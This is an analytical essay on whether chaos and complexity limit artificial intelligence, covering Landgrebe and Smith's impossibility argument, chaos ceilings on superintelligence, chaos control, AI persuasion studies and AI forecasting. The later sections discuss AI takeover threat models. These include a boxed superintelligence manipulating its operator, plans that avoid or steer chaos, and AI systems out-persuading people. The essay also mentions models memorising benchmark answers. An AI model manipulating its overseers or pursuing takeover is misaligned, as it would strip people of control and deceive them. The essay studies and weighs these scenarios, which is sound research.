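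*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), their latest restatement of the argument, relies mainly on non-ergodicity. It gives the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth across all possible players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins as often as they lose has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times as much money after every two rounds, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents.

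Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A model learns from a sample of past data, and low error on that sample indicates how well it will predict new data only if the new data come from the same distribution. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep producing cases outside the old distribution, so good results in training and testing do not guarantee accurate predictions later.

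However, a model can predict well without a guarantee that it will. Neural networks forecast next week's weather well, even though the atmosphere almost never repeats itself. Some features of non-ergodic behaviour can also be easy to forecast. In the gamble, most players will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this example is simple and say that it does not generalise to real complex systems.

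Another of their examples is a better test. They say that the molecules in a bottle of water move ergodically when the water is in perfect equilibrium, but not when someone heats or shakes it. Nobody can follow the molecules in a kettle, but we can still predict when the water will boil. Heating a litre of water from 20 to 100 degrees takes about 335 kilojoules, so a 2-kilowatt kettle that wastes no heat will take just under three minutes.

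### Is the solar system a complex system?

Landgrebe and Smith say that only engineered systems are true logic systems, but that the solar system comes close if we consider only gravity. A sympathetic review, The Hat Cupboard's *Why machines will never rule the world*, uses the solar system as an example of a simple system. It adds that separating a simple system from a complex one, such as the immune system of someone living on a planet, is "always an act of human fiat".

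The planets' orbits are chaotic, though. If one of the seven properties is enough to make a system complex, the solar system is complex, yet astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. According to Serious Science, even 100 million years ahead, the difficulty is predicting Jupiter's position rather than the overall shape of its orbit. Whether the solar system is predictable at a given horizon therefore depends on the quantity being predicted.

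Considering only gravity is a choice about what to predict. It leaves out the Earth's weather and the motion of its liquid core, which are also parts of the solar system. But predictability also depends on the kind of system, since no choice of tolerance would make a pinball's path predictable for centuries. The planets are easier to predict because they are small compared with the distances between them, friction barely affects them, and the Sun's gravity dominates their motion.

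The sea is a harder case for Landgrebe and Smith, because ports rely on tide tables even though the sea is turbulent and constantly driven by outside forces. Landgrebe and Smith treat turbulence as one of the simplest things that mathematics cannot predict, and Rapaport quotes their statement that models of complex systems cannot give predictions reliable enough for technology.

The claim that complex systems have no predictive models is therefore false if it means that no quantity in them can be predicted. Landgrebe and Smith allow for partial successes. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics* they say that mathematics can predict only small portions of reality, and their book rules out only models that are both "synoptic" (covering the whole system) and adequate for building an intelligent machine. Their argument then depends on whether an intelligent machine needs a model of everything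 the brain does or of only part of it.

### Does the model have to be perfect?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, objects that the book reviews the methods now available and explains why each falls short, but contains no proof of impossibility such as Turing's for the halting problem. Several of its key claims are only that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can do the job. The book also cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary breakthrough would never come. Rapaport answers that prehistoric hunters could not have imagined calculus either.

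In a review also called *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI researcher Walid Saba (2022) finds the book's case against present mathematics very convincing, but he too thinks new mathematics might be found. He remarks that "never" is a very long time. This objection seems right, because a survey showing that no known method can build general AI by modelling the brain would not rule out the discovery of one that can.

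Rapaport also argues that the model need not be perfect. People misjudge traffic and miss puns, and their abilities vary widely, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. He adds that any useful model has to leave things out. A description of every atom in a hot-air balloon, for example, would not help someone fly it.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never asked for perfection. They wrote that we cannot model, at any level of exactness, even a parrot that solves a new problem at its first attempt. This answer makes their task harder. If a rough model would be enough, they have to show that every possible model is too rough, not only that the brain's details are unpredictable.

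The book, as quoted by Rapaport, argues that even an approximate model must fail because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". But that is true only when the model is used to predict a particular course of events. A weather model started from the weather on 1 January can't usefully forecast the weather on 1 March, but it can keep producing realistic storms and cold spells for years.

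In the same exchange, Rapaport asked what turbulence had to do with thinking, and Landgrebe and Smith answered that blood flow through the brain is full of it. To support their argument, they would also have to show that the details of the eddies, and not just the total supply of blood, affect what a person thinks.

### Copying a hurricane and making one

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Jonathan Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, considers a related argument that human intelligence may not be computation, because people cope well in a world full of systems that computers cannot model accurately. Simon replies that this depends on what counts as coping well. People prepare for hurricanes with rough computer models, the best tools they have. If that counts, rough models are enough for coping well. If it does not, people do not cope well with hurricanes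 either, and a machine that also fails to may still be as intelligent as they are.

Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument was flawed but denied having made it. In their 2026 restatement, they argue that intelligence is the ability to respond suitably to new situations without any preparation, and that the brain does this. This view avoids Simon's dilemma, but it also means that an intelligent being does not need an accurate model of its surroundings. A driver leaving town ahead of a hurricane, for example, only has to know roughly where the storm is going. The case against machines then has to rest on the difficulty of reproducing the brain.

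Simon distinguishes between copying an individual and producing something of the same type. A model that copies a particular hurricane has to predict where and when it will reach land, while a model that produces hurricanes only has to make storms that form, move and die out as hurricanes do. Chaos soon ruins the landfall prediction, but it does not stop the second model from producing realistic storms. Simon argues that general AI requires only a system with human-level intelligence, not a copy of a particular person or even a system as complex as a human being. He acknowledges that nobody has shown such a system is possible, but the unpredictability of individual people does not rule it out.

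In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith say that a machine can at best partially emulate a mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. A simulated storm produces no rain, but simulating some processes does reproduce them. For example, a simulated calculator really adds numbers. Rapaport thinks cognition is one of these processes, because it consists of handling information. Landgrebe and Smith deny this, and neither the features of complex systems nor chaos theory can settle the disagreement.

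### Building something without a model of it

The third step of the argument is that nobody can emulate a system without a model that predicts its behaviour. Saba objects that engineers can build things they cannot model, such as a program that rewrites itself as it runs. An ordinary computer can run such a program, but no general method can predict what every such program will do, because that method would solve the halting problem. The cellular automaton rule 110 is another example, although it is a logic system by Landgrebe and Smith's definition.

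Saba's example shows that unpredictable machines exist, but not that one of them could be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith also answer that engineers need a mathematical model to make sure that a device does what they want. But in reply to other critics, they said that no mathematical model exists for how tyre friction slows a car or an aircraft, and that a machine needs a testing scheme, which does not have to be mathematical. Tyre makers can test many designs and keep the ones that grip well. Similarly, AI developers train a network and test it, without a model that predicts what it will be able to do.

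Testing gives less assurance than a predictive model because it covers only some of the situations the machine will face. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) suggests that this is the real lesson of the book. People often build things they do not understand, so the complexity of an intelligent system may stop them only from proving that it is safe, not from building it.

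### Whole brain emulation

Simon's distinction is a problem for people who hope to live on as whole brain emulations, because they want a copy of an individual. Landgrebe and Smith say that a full physical description of one brain would have to include the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings that constantly affect them. They argue that nobody could obtain the equations and measurements needed for such a simulation, not that a computer could never run it.

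An emulation would therefore have to use coarse-graining. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, called synapses, according to Astral Codex Ten. With one stored number per synapse, each number would have to represent about a trillion particles. This would work if any two brains with the same stored numbers then behaved in nearly the same way, even if their individual particles differed. The coarse versions of cellular automata have to meet a similar condition, except that the behavior must match exactly.

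Jeffrey Heninger's work on chaos gives two reasons to doubt that a suitable scale exists. First, chaos carries errors from small scales to large ones. Even one extra spike can affect many other neurons, so there is no obvious gap between scales below which an emulator could safely average everything out. Second, as he argues with Johnson, a chaotic system's statistics are predictable only if the system is stationary. A brain learns, so a chance event that leaves a memory today may alter the brain's behaviour years later.

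How much chaos matters for brain emulation depends on how closely the emulation must match the original brain. If the relevant activity is chaotic, the two would soon stop matching spike for spike. But the original brain would also behave differently if it could be started twice from almost the same state. A more reasonable aim is for the emulation to differ from the original no more than two such runs would differ from each other. Nobody can directly measure the difference between two such runs in a living brain.

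Simon points out that people remain the same individuals while changing a great deal, so a person might survive in an emulation that does not match the original in every respect. Whether they would is a question about personal identity as well as prediction.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have mapped all the connections between them, but Astral Codex Ten's reviewer noted in 2023 that they still could not model its behaviour. The wiring diagram evidently leaves out something important, such as the strength of each connection. This is a problem of missing data, which more detailed measurements might solve even if brains are chaotic.

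### Evidence from AI systems

Even if whole brain emulation is impossible, general AI could still be possible if there is another way to build it. Landgrebe and Smith reject the alternatives because, they argue, any machine would have to rely on a fixed mathematical model in a constantly changing world. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough.

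Language models are a test of this step because they do not emulate the brain. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that no mathematical model of human dialogue behaviour was possible, that general AI would have to emulate such behaviour, and that general AI was therefore impossible. Chatbots can now converse at length on almost any subject. Researchers still disagree about whether they have passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages with both, and about whether passing it would show intelligence, as Rapaport (2026) explains in *Has AI Succeeded?*

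Landgrebe and Smith reply that a chatbot only computes likely sequences of symbols and understands nothing. That may be so, but their 2019 argument was about behaviour. To defend it, they need examples of conversations that people can manage and language models cannot, and a reason to think better models will fail too.

The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* extends their case to language models and adds a chapter on the limits of physics. According to the book's website, it also covers practical intelligence, or knowing how to do something. Landgrebe and Smith say that such knowledge works below the level of consciousness, so no training data for it could ever exist. But a machine can sometimes make its own data by trial and error. Their first edition describes how the program AlphaGo found new strategies for the board game Go by playing against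 itself. They could answer that ordinary life lacks the fixed rules of Go.

Their restatement also attacks the tests that AI companies use to demonstrate progress. The best models scored nearly 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, and signs that several companies' models had memorised some of the answers. Memorising answers inflates a model's score, but some of the flawed problems rejected correct solutions, which lowers it.

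Leading models scored about 23 per cent on a harder test that includes private code when the test was released in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith caution that part of the gap arises because the tasks are longer and more difficult. They also accept that compromised tests do not prove general AI is impossible, and that language models are very effective at programming if people check the results carefully.

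Proponents of this argument make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail on new problems kept out of their training data because, they say, machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens they have never seen. Taken literally, this is already wrong. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Even if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, that would leave 10³⁰, while the language model Chinchilla trained on about 10¹² tokens. Most long questions that people type are therefore new to the model, which often answers them well. The prediction has to be about problems that are new in more than their wording.

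In 2023, Astral Codex Ten's reviewer thought machines were still far from solving one such test, the ARC tasks. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, has interactive puzzles whose rules the solver must discover, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best AI score of about 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported 62.7 per cent under its standard conditions. Puzzles are much more limited than ordinary life, and developers can prepare for this style of puzzle, but the result counts against the prediction that machines will fail whenever a problem is new.

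Such results weaken the claim that emulating the brain is the only way to build general AI, because systems that do not emulate a brain keep gaining abilities that Landgrebe and Smith thought required one. The results do not refute the claim, since no list of tests covers everything that people can do. They also have no bearing on whether the brain is a complex system or whether anyone could model the whole of it. Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about both, a machine that works differently from a brain could still match human intelligence.

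## The argument that chaos limits a superintelligence

Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines will never match people. Heninger and Johnson instead suppose that a machine may one day be far more intelligent than anyone, and ask what it would still be unable to do. Their superintelligence can have any amount of thinking power, memory and computation, but must obey the laws of physics. They conclude that for some tasks, no intelligence can exceed a low level of skill.

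### Low ceilings and headroom

The headroom in a task is the gap between human skill and the best possible skill. AI Impacts compares three games. Tic-tac-toe has almost no headroom, because most children learn how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and computers have been better than the best human players since 1997. Pinball also has little headroom for planning, but only because nobody, however intelligent, can predict the ball after a few bounces.

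According to this argument, chaos puts a low limit on a superintelligence's abilities because skill often depends on predicting the results of possible actions. Better measurements extend forecasts of a chaotic system only slightly, so a superintelligence with far better instruments could predict such a system only somewhat further ahead than people can. Any plan that needs a longer forecast would be unreliable.

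AI Impacts applies this argument to a story people sometimes tell about a superintelligence locked in a box. The superintelligence says something to its operator, which slightly changes the operator's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events, too subtle for any human to follow, that ends with factories able to kill everyone. Such a chain would almost certainly pass through something chaotic, so no intelligence could plan it. But AI Impacts found no written example of the story and acknowledges that few people base their fears on it.

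Heninger and Johnson also limit their claim. They expect a superintelligence to predict the statistics of chaotic systems better than people do, except where the statistics themselves change unpredictably. They say many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to improve on human performance. AI Impacts adds that it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, and that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or choose which chaotic pattern occurs.

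With these limits, the claim that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence is well supported. It is much less clear how many important goals depend on those predictions.

### Does intelligence matter less over long horizons?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman say they think unpredictability would limit an AI's advantage in pursuing many of the most important goals. They divide work into short-term tasks, such as designing a bridge, whose results people can judge on their own merits, and long-term ones, such as setting a company's strategy for ten years. Over a long enough horizon, they argue, the world is so unpredictable that the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. An AI engineer would therefore have a large advantage over a human one, but an AI chief executive might have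 little or none.

They use this argument to question the fear that AI systems will take control from people. In their view, an AI system with long-term goals would have to compete against people who have powerful short-term AI tools. They compare this to a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers, and they doubt that the AI-run company would have a decisive advantage.

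Their evidence comes from the test scores of Swedish men at army entrance. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, economists 1.0, and lawyers and judges 0.9. Members of parliament scored 0.7 above average and mayors 0.6. Chief executives ranged from 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in firms with at least 250 employees. Barak and Edelman infer that people who make long-term decisions need less of the ability these tests measure.

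The chief executives' scores could also arise because boards trade some intelligence for other qualities, such as charisma, as Heninger and Johnson suggest on the AI Impacts page. Chief executives of the largest firms scored almost as high as lawyers, and scores rose with firm size, although bigger firms presumably require more complicated decisions. The Swedish data also cover only the human range of intelligence, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it.

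Heninger and Johnson's more basic criticism is that a long horizon reduces the benefit of each further increase in intelligence, but not the skill needed for the best possible performance, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is difficult. They think people with narrow AI tools would probably not keep up with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. A small advantage in each decision could also add up over thousands of decisions.

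### Plans that avoid the unpredictable parts

One reader replied to Heninger and Johnson on LessWrong, an online forum, that a capable planner would choose plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. People already do this with the weather. For example, a farmer who installs irrigation does not need to know which weeks will be dry.

Another commenter objected that Heninger and Johnson had combined two questions, whether a superintelligence would know everything and whether it could greatly outperform people. The commenter imagined an AI system that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually able people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal. Such a system could not forecast next month's weather, but it could do far more than humanity can.

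*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on the same forum, argues that if planners need predictions and chaos makes many predictions impossible, then people should also be unable to carry out ambitious plans. Yet people have travelled to the Moon and eradicated smallpox. This counters the claim that chaos makes a superintelligence impossible or powerless. It does not refute Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that certain skills have a ceiling, which applies to people as well.

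According to the post, there is no good reason to assume that people have already discovered nearly all the predictable structure a superintelligence could exploit, and that is hard to believe while science is still advancing. Someone who wanted to show that chaos would stop a superintelligence from taking over would also have to rule out every plan that avoids the chaos or changes the system. This reply shows that an example such as pinball cannot settle whether chaos would prevent a takeover, though it leaves open how powerful a superintelligence would be.

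### Controlling a chaotic system without a long forecast

A planner can sometimes control a chaotic system that nobody can forecast for long. One LessWrong commenter called chaotic systems "steerable", because a small push can have a large effect later. The planner measures the system often and makes a small correction each time, before the error has grown.

Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for doing this in 1990. It relies on unstable periodic orbits, and a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many of them, as *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains. These orbits are repeating patterns, like the path of a pinball shuttling between two discs. The controller picks one and keeps the system close to it.

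Khovanov, Khovanova and McClintock, in *Noise-induced failures of chaos stabilization*, apply the method to the logistic map, a rule with one variable:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, and r is a setting that the controller can adjust slightly. At r = 3.8 the map is chaotic. One value repeats itself exactly:

x* = 1 − 1/r ≈ 0.7368

But this value is unstable. Near it, each step multiplies x − x* by 2 − r = −1.8, so x jumps from one side of x* to the other and moves further away each time.

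Suppose the controller changes r by a small amount Δr for one step. This adds about x*(1 − x*)Δr, or 0.194Δr, to the next value. The next distance from x* is then roughly

−1.8(xₙ − x*) + 0.194Δr

To make this zero, the controller sets

Δr = 9.28(xₙ − x*)

The table starts both versions of the map at 0.74.

| Step | x without control | x with control | Change in r for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
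| 0 | 0.74000 | 0.74000 | +0.0293 |
| 1 | 0.73112 | 0.73676 | −0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.74702 | 0.73684 | 0.0000 |
| 3 | 0.71813 | 0.73684 | 0.0000 |
| 4 | 0.76919 | 0.73684 | 0.0000 |
| 5 | 0.67464 | 0.73684 | 0.0000 |

The largest change in r is less than 1 per cent. This change brings x very close to the target in one step because the formula is nearly exact, and the next correction removes almost all of the remaining error. The controller never needs to predict more than one step ahead.

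The formula works only near the target, so the controller must wait until x comes close by itself. Khovanov and colleagues switch the control on when x is within 0.01 of x*. At this value of r, x moves between about 0.18 and 0.95. If x visited all parts of that range equally often, it would enter the control window about once every 40 steps. A window a tenth as wide would require smaller changes in r, but the wait would be about ten times as long.

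*The Control of Dynamical Systems* reports a longer test on the same map. The controller held the map on five different repeating patterns in turn, for 2,000 steps each, and never changed r by more than a thousandth of its value. No realistic measurement at the start would have allowed a forecast of 2,000 steps, because if an error grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step, even an error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches a tenth after about 59 steps.

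### What control requires

Astronomers can predict an eclipse from old measurements without affecting the Moon. Controlling a chaotic system requires a steady supply of new measurements, a way to act on the system before the error grows too large, and a target that the system can reach. The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke uses small pushes to hold a system in a pattern it already contains, but small pushes cannot produce every behavior.

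Random disturbances make control harder. Khovanov and colleagues find that control of the logistic map fails when a single disturbance is large enough to push x out of the window, because each correction cancels the effect of earlier disturbances. If the disturbances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0025, this happens about once in 16,000 steps. Doubling the standard deviation to 0.005 raises the rate to about once in 22 steps, and the controller then spends much of its time waiting for x to return to the window.

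Some chaotic systems can be controlled without being measured. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Its motion can be chaotic when it swings freely, but a rapid vibration can hold it upright.

The weather is at the other extreme. AI Impacts notes that people can influence it a little by seeding clouds, but anyone who wanted to control it would have to adjust their actions every day as new errors grew. They would also need detailed measurements and some way to act over a large part of the atmosphere. Greater intelligence might help them design the equipment for this, but they would still need the equipment.

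Control is harder still when other people resist. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that opponents who observe and react quickly can cancel a disturbance even if they are less intelligent than whoever caused it. They can also make some choices at random so that nobody can plan around them. A controller who loses contact with a chaotic system also soon loses control of it. A superintelligence's power in a chaotic setting may therefore depend more on its access to sensors, machines and people than on how far ahead it can predict.

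### Are unpredictable people hard to manipulate?

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may protect people from manipulation. A superintelligence might try to simulate someone, test thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. This method would fail if no simulation can follow a particular brain for long. They think it plausible that persuasion has a fairly low ceiling. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, remarking that being cleverer than a dog does not help much in persuading it to give up a bone.

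*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI system, a human persuader or, as a control, a non-political chat with an AI system. Participants were not told whether their partner was human.

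The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion compared with the control (points out of 100) |
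|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

Coaching may not have helped, since the debaters' improvement was small enough to be due to chance. After adjusting for luck, Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual human persuader who did better than the AI average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

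The AI systems achieved this without simulating anyone's brain. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters. The limit also reduced checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The experiment does not show exactly why more claims help, because the limit changed both the length and the speed of the replies.

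*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Hackenburg's group also found that factual detail mattered much more than tailoring messages to the individual. Another study found that tailored messages worked better, so the evidence on personalisation is mixed. But a persuader doesn't need to forecast one person's reaction in detail. It can use a method that works on average, just as a drug company can sell a useful medicine without knowing which patients it will help.

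The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These results count against the idea that unpredictable brains make people hard to persuade. They are much weaker evidence about the "precise, long-term control" that Heninger and Johnson had in mind. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

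Ordinary forgetting could explain this decline, so it is not evidence of chaos. The decline suggests that anyone who wanted to keep people's opinions from shifting would have to keep talking to them, as a controller has to keep correcting a chaotic system. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations with an AI system would have a lasting effect. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers, and people may react differently to a friend or to someone they distrust.

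### AI forecasters and world events

Forecasts of world events are a more direct test of how much prediction can improve. In forecasting contests, people give probabilities for outcomes such as who will win an election or what oil will cost in September, and organisers score them when the outcomes are known. Superforecasters are the people with the best records in these contests. Chaos may limit some of these forecasts, but nobody has equations for world politics from which to calculate the limit.

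AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published analyses, professional forecasters outscored AI systems in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although one of those leads was small enough to be chance. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI systems would pass them by mid-2027.

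By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed on the institute's own test. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases. In September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

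Neither result proves that AI systems are better than the best people. The company Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts collected in 2024. The people who enter the Metaculus Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup's questions cover only about four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, but accepts that AI systems are now close to human performance.

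He thinks the main advantage of AI systems is the amount of research they can do. An AI system can do work in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, a system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This advantage comes from finding and using information that already exists, so it does not depend on overcoming chaos.

An AI that matches the best human forecasters could still be far from the limit of what can be predicted, and so could they. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, suggests that skill still matters. Superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen and which would not, as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. If the main limit had been exponential growth in one small starting error, the superforecasters would have needed far more accurate starting information.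 For example, if that error grew tenfold in 60 days, it would grow 100,000-fold in 300 days, and their information would have had to be 10,000 times more accurate. The regular forecasters were more probably missing facts or using them badly.

There is also some evidence that forecasting accuracy improves little beyond a certain point. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions, where each forecaster sees the current market price. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than that price. None did reliably better, after a correction for the number tested. Market prices might therefore be close to the best possible forecasts. But they could also be hard to beat because they combine many people's knowledge, and a better forecaster might still find something those people missed.

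Trading profits do not settle the question either. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in the market's history, but among so many traders, someone is likely to be extraordinarily lucky.

To choose a plan, a superintelligence would need a different kind of forecast, one of what each possible action would cause. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse about a year ago on questions about what would follow if some other event happened. AI forecasters, like human experts, have also underestimated progress in AI, and nobody has been able to test them properly on questions that take decades to answer.

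The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to study forecasts about causes. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay the game many times. They can then compare an AI system's forecast with the range of outcomes, which nobody can do with a real election.
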